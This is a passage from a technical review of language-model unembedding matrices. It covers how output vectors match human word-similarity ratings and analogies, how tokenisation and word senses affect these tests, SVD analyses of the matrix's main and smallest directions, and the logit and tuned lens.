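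Vectors built from the formula alone also approximately reproduced the right angles. Park and colleagues had derived these angles from how a concept vector should act when added to a hidden state, but Nava and Wyart showed that word co-occurrence statistics are enough to produce them. The pattern can therefore be real and related to meaning without showing that the model has a special mechanism for handling categories. However, Nava and Wyart's mathematics covers word2vec and does not establish how Gemma's training produced the same pattern.

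### King minus man plus woman

Analogies test whether the same relation has the same direction for different words. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model in which each word has two yes-or-no attributes, rank and gender. If the vectors keep only the component for rank, "king" and "queen" have the same vector, as do "man" and "woman", so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals both "king" and "queen". If the vectors also keep the component for gender, the result equals only "queen".

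Real differences between word vectors are only roughly parallel, which makes the sum "king" − "man" + "woman" much less reliable for finding "queen". Suppose the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" have the same length and a cosine of 0.3. In 2,048 dimensions, that is more than ten times the typical cosine between random directions. Yet the sum is 1 step length from "king" and 1.18 from "queen". It is closer to "queen" only if the cosine exceeds 0.5. For this reason, researchers usually exclude the query words from the answers.

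A matrix can contain a gender direction and still fail the analogy test. Park, Choe and Veitch's test of concept directions in LLaMA-2-7B avoided this problem because it compared the differences within word pairs and did not require the vector sum to be closest to the right word.

Guha tested the king–queen analogy on input embeddings and found "queen" in the top 40 but not first, even with tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women" excluded. The listed exclusions did not cover other tokens containing "man". The result is little evidence about output vectors unless the model ties its input and output embeddings.

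Spelling may be part of the difficulty. *ICA Lens* (2026) breaks down the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B with independent component analysis, which looks for directions on which a few tokens score unusually high. "Queen" scores high on a component for words about women and on one for the letter Q. "King" scores high on components for the letter K, word form and common tokens. The step from "king" to "queen" therefore includes a change from K to Q that the step from "man" to "woman" does not.

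## Agreement with human judgements of word meaning

Category lists and analogies test relations that a researcher has chosen in advance. Human ratings allow a broader comparison, because a person can rate any two words, however they are related. Output vectors agree with such ratings, in some models quite closely. But most published scores come from input embeddings or tied matrices, and nearly all the words tested are common words with their own token.

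### Similar words and related words

Most studies use two collections of ratings. For WordSim-353, 13 to 16 people rated each of 353 word pairs. For SimLex-999, 500 people rated 999 pairs of nouns, verbs and adjectives. The rating test measures how well the cosines between word vectors match these scores.

The result depends on what the raters had to judge. "Car" and "truck" are similar because they are the same kind of thing. "Car" and "road" are related because cars drive on roads, but they are not similar. The SimLex-999 dataset covers only similarity, while MEN and MTurk-771 mainly cover relatedness. WordSim-353 mixes the two, so Agirre and colleagues (2009) divided it into a similarity set and a relatedness set.

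An invented example with four pairs shows how much this can matter.

| Pair | Cosine | Similarity rating | Relatedness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa, chair | 0.60 | 9 | 8 |
| car, truck | 0.50 | 8 | 7 |
| car, road | 0.10 | 2 | 9 |
| sofa, road | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The pairs have the same order by cosine as by similarity rating, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1. The correlation between the cosines and the relatedness ratings is only 0.4, because people rate "car" and "road" as the most related pair.

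Vectors from word2vec and similar programs usually match human judgements of relatedness better than judgements of similarity. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that they score 0.37 to 0.48 on SimLex-999, which tests similarity, and 0.74 to 0.81 on MEN, which tests relatedness. It attributes the gap to the fact that these programs learn from words that occur near each other.

### Scores for output vectors

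Press and Wolf compared both matrices of a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with those of word2vec. All the models in this table were trained on text8, a sample of Wikipedia. The scores are Spearman correlations between cosines and human ratings.

| Test | word2vec, input | word2vec, output | LSTM, input | LSTM, output | LSTM, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
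| Verb-143 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| MEN | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rare-Word | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The LSTM's output vectors scored higher than its input embeddings on every test. In a version trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, the output vectors scored 0.13 on SimLex-999 and the input embeddings 0.02. A likely reason is that most input embeddings, unlike output vectors, receive few updates in a small corpus.

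In the table, the LSTM's output vectors scored much lower than word2vec's input vectors (the ones people normally use) on MEN, at 0.50 against 0.66, but only slightly lower on SimLex-999, at 0.27 against 0.30. This is what we would expect if predicting the exact next word brings the output vectors of interchangeable words together more than those of merely associated words, but two small models are weak evidence for it.

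Changing how a transformer is trained can greatly alter its agreement with human judgements while hardly changing the quality of its predictions. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* compared two models with the architecture of GPT-2 Medium, which ties its weights. One was trained normally. For the other, the researchers weakened the updates that move rare tokens' vectors away from other tokens' contexts. Both models had an overall perplexity of 15.51, but the correlation with human judgements was higher for the second model, at 0.55 rather than 0.34 on MEN and 0.65 rather than 0.35 on RG65, a set of 65 word pairs. The second model did predict rare tokens better, with a perplexity of 75 rather than 439. Still, the normal model's lower scores probably understate what it had learned about common words.

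A large shared offset is one cause of low scores, but Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also report low scores without one. They trained the tied embeddings of a 125M model on 5 billion tokens with plain gradient descent and momentum, using six step sizes. The offset was always about 1% of the average vector length, yet the average correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.49. With Coupled Adam, their modified optimiser, the offset was just as small and the correlation was 0.55. The smallest and largest step sizes gave almost the same loss (3.23 and 3.24) but correlations of 0.33 and 0.48. Scores on the rating test therefore depend on both what the model has learned and how the optimiser has spread out the vectors.

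### Pythia and OLMo during training

Papadimitriou and Prince tracked agreement with human ratings during training, using 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. Both models have separate input and output embeddings. The main results are for Pythia's input embeddings, and the results for the output vectors are in an appendix.

Their distance measure uses only the rank order of each vector's entries, which limits the influence of a few oversized coordinates. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of almost exactly 1 because the first entry outweighs the rest, but their rank correlation is only 0.2. A drawback is that the measure depends on the model's axes. Flipping the sign of one coordinate in every vector leaves all cosines unchanged but alters the ranks.

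Agreement with SimLex-999 came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. Papadimitriou and Prince also tested whether words were closer together if they shared a part of speech, dictionary tags or a verb class. In Pythia, these three grammatical correlations peaked early and then settled at a lower level. OLMo's results were similar, except that its correlation with part of speech kept rising.

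The finished model's input embeddings agreed with people about similarity far more than about relatedness.

| WordSim-353 set | Pythia-12B, input embeddings | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Relatedness | 0.21 | 0.50 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the Spearman correlations from the LSTM. According to their methods section, Papadimitriou and Prince used Kendall's tau, which takes two word pairs at a time and counts how often the vectors and the human ratings give the same answer about which pair is closer in meaning. Without ties, a tau of 0.56 means the answers match 78% of the time, and 0.21 means about 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

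The gap between Pythia and GloVe probably comes from what each learns to predict. GloVe learns from how often words occur near each other, and both "car" and "road" occur near "drive" and "traffic". A language model predicts the next word, and the text after "car" is more like the text after "truck" than the text after "road". The same argument applies to output vectors, because "she parked the" can precede "car" or "truck" but is unlikely to precede "road".

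The size of the gap is less certain for output vectors. Papadimitriou and Prince describe the output results as very similar, but they present them as curves without stating values. The figures of 0.56 and 0.21 are for the input matrix.

### Why the two matrices can both agree with people

The two matrices can match human ratings about equally well without closely matching each other. In Pythia, the correlation between the distances in the two matrices was low throughout training. It peaked around 15% of the way through training, at the same time as the linguistic measures, and then fell. Frequent words had more similar relationships in the two matrices than rare words did.

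Press and Wolf found the same mismatch in recurrent networks. The rank correlation between input and output distances was 0.13 in their small LSTM and 0.16 in a larger one, compared with 0.77 in word2vec. Tied vectors were more similar to the untied model's output vectors (0.65 and 0.77) than to its input embeddings (0.31 and 0.45).

Two sets of distances can both correlate with human ratings without correlating with each other. If each has a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with the same ratings, their correlation with each other can be anywhere between −0.5 and 1, since each could match a different part of what people judge. The two comparisons also cover different words. The ratings cover several hundred hand-picked pairs of mostly familiar words, while the comparison between matrices also includes rare words and the many pairs that have no particular relation.

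### The growing influence of word frequency

The vectors kept changing long after their agreement with the ratings had levelled off. To find out whether word frequency was involved, Papadimitriou and Prince counted words in C4, a large collection of web text, and calculated two sets of distances between words. One was the difference in frequency rank, so the most common word and the third most common were 2 apart. The other was the difference in raw counts, which put the same two words 2.3 billion apart. The match between Pythia's input embeddings and the rank distances rose steadily throughout training, while the match with the raw-count distances rose and fell.

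Arranging words by frequency can reduce a matrix's agreement with human judgements of meaning. "Car" and "automobile" mean nearly the same thing, but "car" is much more common, so a matrix that increasingly arranges words by frequency may separate them. Papadimitriou and Prince could not isolate the effect of frequency from that of grammar, because the most frequent words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of".

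They also listed the word pairs whose distance changed most between step 20,000 and step 142,000. Nearly all the pairs that moved closer were rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "redshift" and "redshifts" or "qubit" and "qubits". Many of the pairs that moved apart consisted of a common word and a word fragment, such as "of" and "teasp". SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 would miss most of this late learning because they contain few rare words and do not test whether a noun is close to its plural.

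### Human rating scales in the token vectors

A single rating for each pair of words does not show in what way the two are alike. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline used ratings of individual words on scales such as kind to cruel or soft to hard. Psychologists have collected such ratings since the 1950s and found that three broad dimensions account for much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

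The ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, and each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale. For each scale, Kozlowski and colleagues took the vector differences within ten pairs of opposites, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged them to get a direction. They then computed the cosine between that direction and the vector of each word in the survey.

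The main tests used three Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. These models have tied weights, so the results describe their unembedding matrices too. Across 28 scales and 301 words, the correlation between the cosines and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Correlations were somewhat weaker for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Some of those models, including the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so results from their embedding matrices are not evidence about their output vectors.

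The scales were also related to each other in the model much as they were in the survey. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlated across the 301 words, first in the ratings and then in Gemma-3-12B's vectors. The two sets of correlations matched at 0.82. When they used the model's whole vocabulary instead of the survey words, the match was 0.73. The cosines between the directions matched the survey correlations at 0.76, so the pattern does not depend only on which words the survey included.

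Three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation in the models' scores on the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. In the Gemma models, the first component was evaluation, as in the survey. The second ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", which is closer to vividness than to potency. The third roughly matched activity.

The comparison with unrelated scales favors the models, because if a matrix's vectors spread much more widely along a few directions than along the rest, the scores on almost any 28 directions will have a few large components. A better control would use directions between random pairs of words. This uneven spread does not explain the match of 0.82 with the survey, which depends on which scales go together.

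Kozlowski and colleagues then tested whether these relations affect the model's answers. They asked the model whether it associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. They then moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, restored its original length, and asked again. The model became more likely to answer "kind", although they had not moved the vector along the direction for kindness. They repeated this for every combination of scales, using all ten pairs of opposites and both orders of the answers.

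These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the 1B model, the most closely aligned scales changed each other's answers by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects were smaller in the 12B and 27B models but followed the same pattern.

This is evidence that the geometry of a tied matrix affects behaviour, but only through its input role. The experiment moved the vector of a word in the question and measured the probabilities of words in the answer, whose output vectors did not change. Changing the output vector for "winter" would have affected only the logit of "winter" itself, so the experiment does not test how the output vectors affect behaviour.

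Other relations between words may not have a general direction. Proietti and Lenci (2025), as described in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), looked for a direction from wholes to parts in the embedding and unembedding layers of LLaMA-2-7B. Using about 1,000 word pairs, they found one only within particular categories, such as vehicles and mammals. Similarly, Park, Choe and Veitch found no clear direction from a thing to its part in the same model.

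### Scores under different measures

No published study appears to have tested raw, centred and whitened cosines between one model's output vectors against the same word-pair ratings. The closest evidence is mixed. Papadimitriou and Prince repeated their rating tests on Pythia's input embeddings with cosine and with Euclidean distance, and got nearly the same results as with ranks. But in Gemma 3's tied matrices, whitening lowered agreement with the rating scales.

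The choice of similarity measure also matters for hidden states. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested the vectors that a language model forms for concepts after reading 48 demonstrations. With cosine, the vectors scored 0.705 on SimLex-999 and 0.668 on MTurk-771, a relatedness test. With rank correlation, the same vectors scored 0.771 and 0.755.

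### Why hidden states cannot stand in for the matrix

Those high scores are for vectors that the whole network computes from a long prompt. They reflect the information a model can compute about a word, not just what the word's output vector contains. Models designed to produce embeddings can score even higher on some tests. *One Word Is Not Enough* reached 0.81 on WordSim-353 and 0.86 on MEN by placing each word in a short prompt.

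Low scores for hidden states are equally uninformative about the matrix. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, gave single words to several models and used the final hidden state as the word's vector. LLaMA3-8B, Mistral and OLMo each got 5% of a large set of analogies right by the usual vector sum, while GloVe got 35%. But the model uses the final hidden state after "bank" to score the next token, so that state should be close in angle to the output vectors of likely next words, such as "account", and need not resemble the output vector of "bank".

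Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared the hidden states of eight models with the models' own judgements instead of people's. Each question gave a model a noun and 16 candidates, and asked for the two most related to it. The 313 questions for each noun covered every other noun in a 5,000-noun vocabulary once. Two nouns counted as similar if the model chose similar words for them. These similarities matched the hidden states better than those from free association, in which the model listed any five words it associated with a noun.

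Schiekiera and colleagues did not measure output vectors, and they left out input embeddings because these tend to reflect a word's form more than its use in context. Their method would still suit the unembedding matrix well, because it would show whether the distances between output vectors match the similarities in the same model's responses, without using human ratings as the standard.

### Words that have no vector of their own

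People rate words, but the unembedding matrix has one vector per token. Pythia and OLMo share a vocabulary of 50,688 entries. About 28,000 of these are whole words or the beginnings of words, and the rest are pieces that continue a word.

Averaging the output vectors of a word's pieces would not reliably give the vector that the whole word would have had, because the pieces have different roles and do not divide the word's meaning between them. Suppose a tokeniser splits "teaspoon" into "teasp" and "oon". Producing "teasp" determines the word, so the output vector for "teasp" has to match contexts about cooking and measuring. The model can then predict "oon" from the spelling. A beginning like "un", on the other hand, needs a single output vector that matches the contexts of "unhappy", "unlock" and hundreds of other words.

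Researchers therefore usually keep to words with a single token. Papadimitriou and Prince could still use 983 of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999, but only because its words are common. Kozlowski and colleagues had to drop 59 of their 360 words. Agreement is also weaker for uncommon words. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, even the improved model scored only 0.36 on a collection of rare words, compared with 0.55 to 0.65 on the other three collections. High scores on the standard tests therefore apply to the best-trained part of the vocabulary.

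### Several vectors for one word

Many common words have the opposite problem of having several entries in the vocabulary. Most tokenisers have one entry for a word with a space before it and another for the same word without the space (*Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, 2026), and "The", "the" and "THE" usually have separate entries. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) estimates that around 40% of the entries in large models' vocabularies are near duplicates, which differ from another entry only in spacing, capitals or a plural ending.

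These variants crowd neighbour lists. If the vocabulary contains "king", "King", "KING" and "kings", each with and without a leading space, the seven variants of "king" could take seven of the ten places on its list. "Queen" would then come eighth at best, even if it were the closest word with a different meaning. An analyst studying meaning has to merge the variants before counting neighbours.

The rating test avoids the crowding because each pair consists of two different words, but the analyst still has to choose a variant of each word. In running text, "king" almost always has a space before it. The version without a space follows quotation marks and brackets, or completes a longer word such as "Dorking", so its output vector has to match those contexts. "King" with a capital is also a surname. A study that looks up the wrong variant could report a low score for a matrix that represents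 the word well. *One Word Is Not Enough* found that putting spaces around a word could change scores even in dedicated embedding models. The spaces raised one model's score on SimLex-999 by 0.21 and lowered another's on WordSim-353 by 0.17, while some models were unaffected.

### One vector for every sense

"Bank" can mean a business that lends money or the side of a river. Its output vector has to produce a high logit in both kinds of context, so training pulls the vector towards the hidden states of both. If "loan" were (1, 0) and "shore" were (0, 1), a vector equally close to both would be (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. But a person who sees "bank" next to "loan" thinks only of the financial sense and may rate the pair as very closely related.

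More senses lower the possible scores further. If the directions of a word's senses are at right angles, the squares of the word's cosines with them cannot add up to more than 1, so with four equally strong senses, none of the cosines can exceed 0.5. Words with many meanings will therefore tend to look less related to their associates than people judge them to be. Common words often have many meanings, so this affects the standard tests as well.

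A word's high cosine with two unrelated words also limits how far apart those two can be. If "bank" had a cosine of 0.8 with both "loan" and "shore", it would be 37 degrees from each. "Loan" and "shore" could then be at most 74 degrees apart, a cosine of at least 0.28. If "bank" instead had a cosine of 0.3 with each, which is more typical of vectors in thousands of dimensions, "loan" and "shore" could have a cosine of zero or even a negative one.

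The model can resolve this ambiguity from context instead of in the matrix. When it predicts "bank" after a sentence about fishing, the hidden state already represents the river, and the output vector only has to match that state. Later layers can also use the surrounding words to identify the sense of "bank" when the model reads it. Cao and colleagues, drawing on lexical semantics, say that the word supplies the candidate senses and the context determines which one is appropriate.

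## The main directions of the matrix and the tokens on them

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the output vectors extend furthest, and an analyst then reads the tokens that lie furthest along each one. Unlike tests based on word ratings, categories or analogies, SVD doesn't require a researcher to choose words or relations in advance. Many of the resulting lists are readable, but the tokens in the most coherent ones share a script or a spelling more often than a meaning.

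Zhao and Thrampoulidis trace the idea to latent semantic analysis, a method from the 1990s that applied SVD to tables of how often each word occurs in each document.

### How a direction gets its list of tokens

SVD writes the unembedding matrix as a product of three matrices:

W = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a singular direction v_i, a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. S contains the singular values s_i, from largest to smallest. Each column of U gives every token y a score on one direction:

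u_i(y) = w_y·v_i / s_i

A token scores high if its output vector has a large positive component along the direction. If the hidden state were c·v_i, the token's logit would be c·s_i·u_i(y), so for positive c the tokens at the top of the list would have the highest logits. Real hidden states combine many directions, so a list does not show what the model is likely to write.

The four output vectors in the whitening example are (9, 3) for "king", (9, −3) for "queen", (11, 3) for "man" and (11, −3) for "woman". The first singular direction is (1, 0), with a singular value of 20.1, and the second is (0, 1), with a value of 6. All four words have positive scores on the first direction because it mostly captures their shared offset, (10, 0). Centring removes this offset, so the direction from female to male then comes first, with a value of 6, and the direction from royal to ordinary comes second,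 with a value of 2.

Changing the sign of both v_i and u_i doesn't change the matrix, so every direction has two lists of tokens, one for each end. One end of the gender direction has "king" and "man", and the other has "queen" and "woman". For this reason, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), which applies SVD to attention heads, interprets the two ends separately.

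Directions with nearly equal singular values are also unstable. If two values are exactly equal, rotating the two directions by any angle within their plane gives an equally valid decomposition with different token lists. After whitening, all the singular values are equal, so the matrix no longer has main directions.

### Lists from three models

Miyashita decomposed the unembedding matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, which has untied weights, and of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have tied weights. For each of the first 30 directions, Miyashita took the 20 highest-scoring tokens at one end and calculated a coherence score, the average cosine between their output vectors.

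| Model | First singular value | Second | Ratio | Average coherence | Highest coherence | Tokens on the most coherent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Punctuation and function words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | 0.39 | 0.88 | Old English spellings |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | 0.25 | 0.64 | Korean script |

The coherence figures are approximate. The paper's appendix gives 0.41 for the first direction of GPT-OSS instead of 0.30, and its text gives 0.66 for two other Korean directions in Qwen.

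Gemma's old spellings use the long s, a letter that printers dropped around 1800, as in "myſelf" and "Houſe". Other coherent lists in Gemma contain closing brackets from code (0.75) and French plural adjectives such as "sauvages" and "actuels" (0.62). Scores are lower for lists with a common topic. In GPT-OSS, a list about online business, with "ecommerce", "advertiser" and "Etsy", scores 0.12, while a list of single letters after an underscore, such as "_m" and "_k", scores 0.34.

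Some lists that look topical could also have formed around word shape. Miyashita describes "INTERNAL", "VALID" and "REQUIRED" as the vocabulary of formal specifications, but every word on that list is in capitals. "Instances", "Arguments" and "Dependencies" are software terms but also capitalised plurals, and another list contains plurals as unrelated as "pizzas", "buses" and "laptops". Gemma's list of adverbs, which scores 0.28, is better evidence of grouping by meaning, because many of them, such as "ironically", "obviously" and "inevitably", express a speaker's attitude to a statement.

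### How often a random direction looks meaningful

One GPT-OSS list contains "auditor", "evangel", "imperson", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot". Miyashita suggests that these tokens share a concept of authority and its subversion. To judge this interpretation, we need to know how often people find a theme in the tokens on an arbitrary direction.

An informal check in GPT-2-large, which has tied weights, listed the ten tokens whose vectors were closest in angle to each of several random vectors. In perhaps a fifth of the lists, many of the tokens had something in common, such as being third-person verbs in the present tense. At that rate, about six of 30 arbitrary directions would seem to have a theme. This estimate is one person's impression of one model, but Miyashita reports no comparison with random directions.

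In 2022, interpretability researchers applied SVD to the weight matrices inside GPT-2 and used the model's token vectors to list tokens for each singular direction. They judged 70 to 80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers to be interpretable, whereas matrices of random numbers gave no meaningful lists. This control was too weak. The vectors of related tokens already lie close together, so a list drawn from real token vectors can look meaningful even if the direction is random. A fairer test would mix singular and random directions and ask readers to judge the lists without knowing which kind of direction produced each one.

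Tokens with nearly identical vectors have nearly the same score on every direction, so one tight cluster can fill the top-token lists for several directions. This seems to have happened in Gemma, where many of the same long-s words score highest on the first, fifth and sixth directions, with coherence scores of 0.89 to 0.90. The three directions are at right angles, so the repetition is evidence of one compact group of tokens rather than three separate concepts.

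### The offset, and what the lists say about training

Miyashita did not centre the matrices, which affects both the ratio and the coherence score. A large mean vector increases the first singular value, so a high ratio may reflect only the mean. A large mean also raises the cosines between unrelated tokens, so Gemma's average of 0.39 is hard to interpret without the average cosine for 20 random tokens from the same matrix.

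The first direction often reflects token frequency as well. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) notes that in LLaMA-2's untied unembedding matrix, a token's position on the first direction closely reflects how common it is. The first list in GPT-OSS fits this pattern, with the comma, "and", "the" and "a" near the top. Gemma's long-s words are rare in modern text, so its first list could be the rare end of a similar direction. Listing the tokens at the other end would help settle this.

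Miyashita infers from the long-s lists that Google trained Gemma on a substantial amount of text printed before the nineteenth century. This is a conjecture, since the paper does not examine the training data. The cluster could also form if Gemma saw very little of this text, because tokens that hardly ever occur in training also end up with similar output vectors. The presence of these words in the vocabulary is evidence only about the text used to build the tokeniser.

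The paper's claims about design are also conjectures, and none of its experiments test them. One is that a few large singular values make Gemma's output easier to control. Another is that the flatter pattern in Qwen reflects less carefully selected data. A third, which the paper labels unverified, is that Google trained Gemma to have this structure.

Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions is more informative for Gemma than for Qwen. Gemma's token lists stayed the same and its coherence scores changed by less than 0.003, so instruction tuning hardly altered the main directions. In Qwen, some lists changed from brackets and punctuation to words in several languages. Miyashita attributes this to a reorganisation of the matrix, but the lists could also have changed because a direction's sign flipped, which swaps the lists at its two ends, or because directions with similar singular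 values mixed.

Miyashita also reports that several Qwen lists, in both versions, contain vocabulary too ethically inappropriate to publish, so readers cannot check these lists in the paper. Because the analysis did not involve generating text, it does not show how readily the model would use these words.

Miyashita also defines a score meant to find glitch tokens. A token's score is the sum of s_i|u_i(y)| over all directions, which equals the sum of the absolute values of its output vector's coordinates along them, so tokens with short vectors tend to score low. In GPT-OSS, 9,819 tokens (4.9%) scored more than two standard deviations below the average. The lowest-scoring tokens included reserved entries, Chinese gambling spam and one well-known glitch token, but Miyashita did not measure the score's accuracy against a labelled collection.

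### The smallest directions

Anyone who reads only the top lists assumes that directions with small singular values matter less. Cancedda tested this by dividing the singular directions of LLaMA-2's unembedding matrix into 20 equal bands and removing some of the bands from the model's internal states. Removing the last band, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, after an early layer did unexpected damage.

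The cause was a mechanism called an attention sink. Each attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, and when none of them is relevant, it puts most of the total on the first token. In the 13B model, an early layer gives that token a very large vector, almost entirely within the last band, where it has little direct effect on the logits. The other heads use this vector to identify the sink. When Cancedda kept the last band and removed a quarter of the directions just above it after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

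This explanation concerns the middle of the network. But Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the last band in the final hidden state, where no later layer can use it. Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, some tied and some untied. Xu centred the matrix and included in it the gain from the final normalisation layer.

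For each text, Xu replaced the hidden state's component in the last band with its average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The replacement changed the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48% of texts, compared with 10 to 29% under random changes.

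The explanation is that a singular value counts all tokens equally:

s_i² = Σ_y (w_y·v_i)²

After "She poured the milk into the", for example, "cup" and "glass" may be the only likely words. If their output vectors differ along a direction where the rest of the vocabulary hardly varies, that direction has a small singular value but can still determine which word is more probable. Xu found that the last band contained several times its 5% share of the squared difference between the two most probable tokens. Much of this was due to frequency, as the band's share was 7 to 11 times as large for pairs of tokens drawn according to their average probability as for pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The share for the two most probable tokens in each text was 29 to 59% larger than for the frequency-matched pairs.

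About a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the band's effect on the loss. In nine of the ten models, removing the first band raised the loss at least as much as removing the last band. The top lists therefore describe important directions, but they miss many of the distinctions a model uses to choose between plausible next words.

*Small Singular Values Matter* found that both the largest and the smallest singular values of weight matrices inside transformers differ from what random matrices would produce, which suggests that training shapes both ends. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes using SVD to interpret directions in the feed-forward layers, as an alternative to training sparse autoencoders.

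### Removing both ends from text embeddings

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search engines and other programs use these vectors to compare passages, and a language model can produce them from its final hidden states. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) multiplied such vectors by the unembedding matrix and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly common ones, such as "the", "a" and the comma, regardless of the passage's subject.

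They looked for the directions responsible in three steps:

1. Estimate each token's frequency p from a large open text collection, and calculate the hidden state whose logits come closest to log p. This is W⁺ log p, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix.
2. Remove one singular direction at a time from this hidden state.
3. Measure how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens change.

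Removing direction i changes token y's logit by u_i(y) times the dot product of u_i and log p. The singular value cancels, so even directions with the smallest singular values can have a large effect. The changes were largest at both ends of the ranking, which Wu and colleagues call the edge spectrum. Their method, EmbedFilter, removes both ends from a text embedding and keeps a middle block of directions. After this filtering, Llama's top tokens for a passage about a model's internal activations included "activations" and "representations".

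They tested it on 49 datasets from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. They obtained the embeddings with two existing prompts: PromptEOL, which asks for a one-word summary, and ECHO, which repeats the text. The full vectors have 896 dimensions in Qwen and 4,096 in the other two models.

| Model | Prompt | Unfiltered | Half the dimensions | A quarter | An eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | PromptEOL | 50.07 | 54.57 | 53.47 | 51.43 |
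| | ECHO | 46.03 | 52.55 | 51.50 | 49.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | PromptEOL | 55.13 | 56.79 | 56.78 | 56.46 |
| | ECHO | 53.52 | 57.70 | 57.32 | 56.61 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | PromptEOL | 49.47 | 51.50 | 52.26 | 52.35 |
| | ECHO | 53.21 | 56.10 | 56.25 | 55.82 |

Filtering raised every average. The largest gain was 14.1%, for Qwen with ECHO at half the dimensions. Keeping a random half of Qwen's coordinates lowered its PromptEOL score to 49.27, so using fewer dimensions does not explain the improvement. Whitening the text embeddings, which requires a separate set of texts, raised the score to 53.04, less than EmbedFilter did.

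Most of the gain came from removing the directions with the smallest singular values. In Qwen, removing only that half raised the PromptEOL score to 53.19, while removing only the half with the largest singular values lowered it to 47.53. This does not contradict Xu's finding that the smallest directions matter most for their size, because predicting the next word and searching for passages on the same subject need different information. Prediction often means choosing between common words such as "the" and "a", a choice that the search can ignore.

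## Using the matrix as a dictionary for the rest of the model

Wu and colleagues multiplied a text embedding by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens it favours. Researchers do the same with hidden states from earlier layers and with individual weights, using the matrix as a dictionary that turns a model's internal vectors into words. Many of the resulting token lists are readable, but each comes from comparing an internal vector with the output vectors, not from comparing the output vectors with each other.

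### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes the hidden state h_ℓ from layer ℓ and skips every layer above it. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W directly:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(h_ℓ))

This can work because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier observations that the stream often hardly changes in the last layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the lens assumes a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output.

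The toy vocabulary of "cat", "dog" and "the" shows how this can fail. Suppose a middle layer stores the state (2, 1) with its coordinates swapped, as (1, 2), and later layers swap them back. The model's final logits are 3, 2.8 and 3, so "the" ties with "cat" for first. The logit lens computes 3, 2.6 and 0 from the swapped state and ranks "the" last.

Real models have similar problems. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the covariance of hidden states differs more between layers that are further apart. The logit lens was biased towards some tokens, unreliable in early layers, and useless on BLOOM and OPT. Their tuned lens gives each layer its own affine map (a matrix plus a fixed vector), trained to make the reading match the model's final prediction. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, it was more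 predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

Training the map to match the model's final prediction can make it misdescribe middle layers. If a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a middle layer may represent "Texas" before a later one represents "Austin". The training pushes the map's reading of the middle layer towards "Austin", even if "Texas" is the more accurate description.

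### Reading the weights

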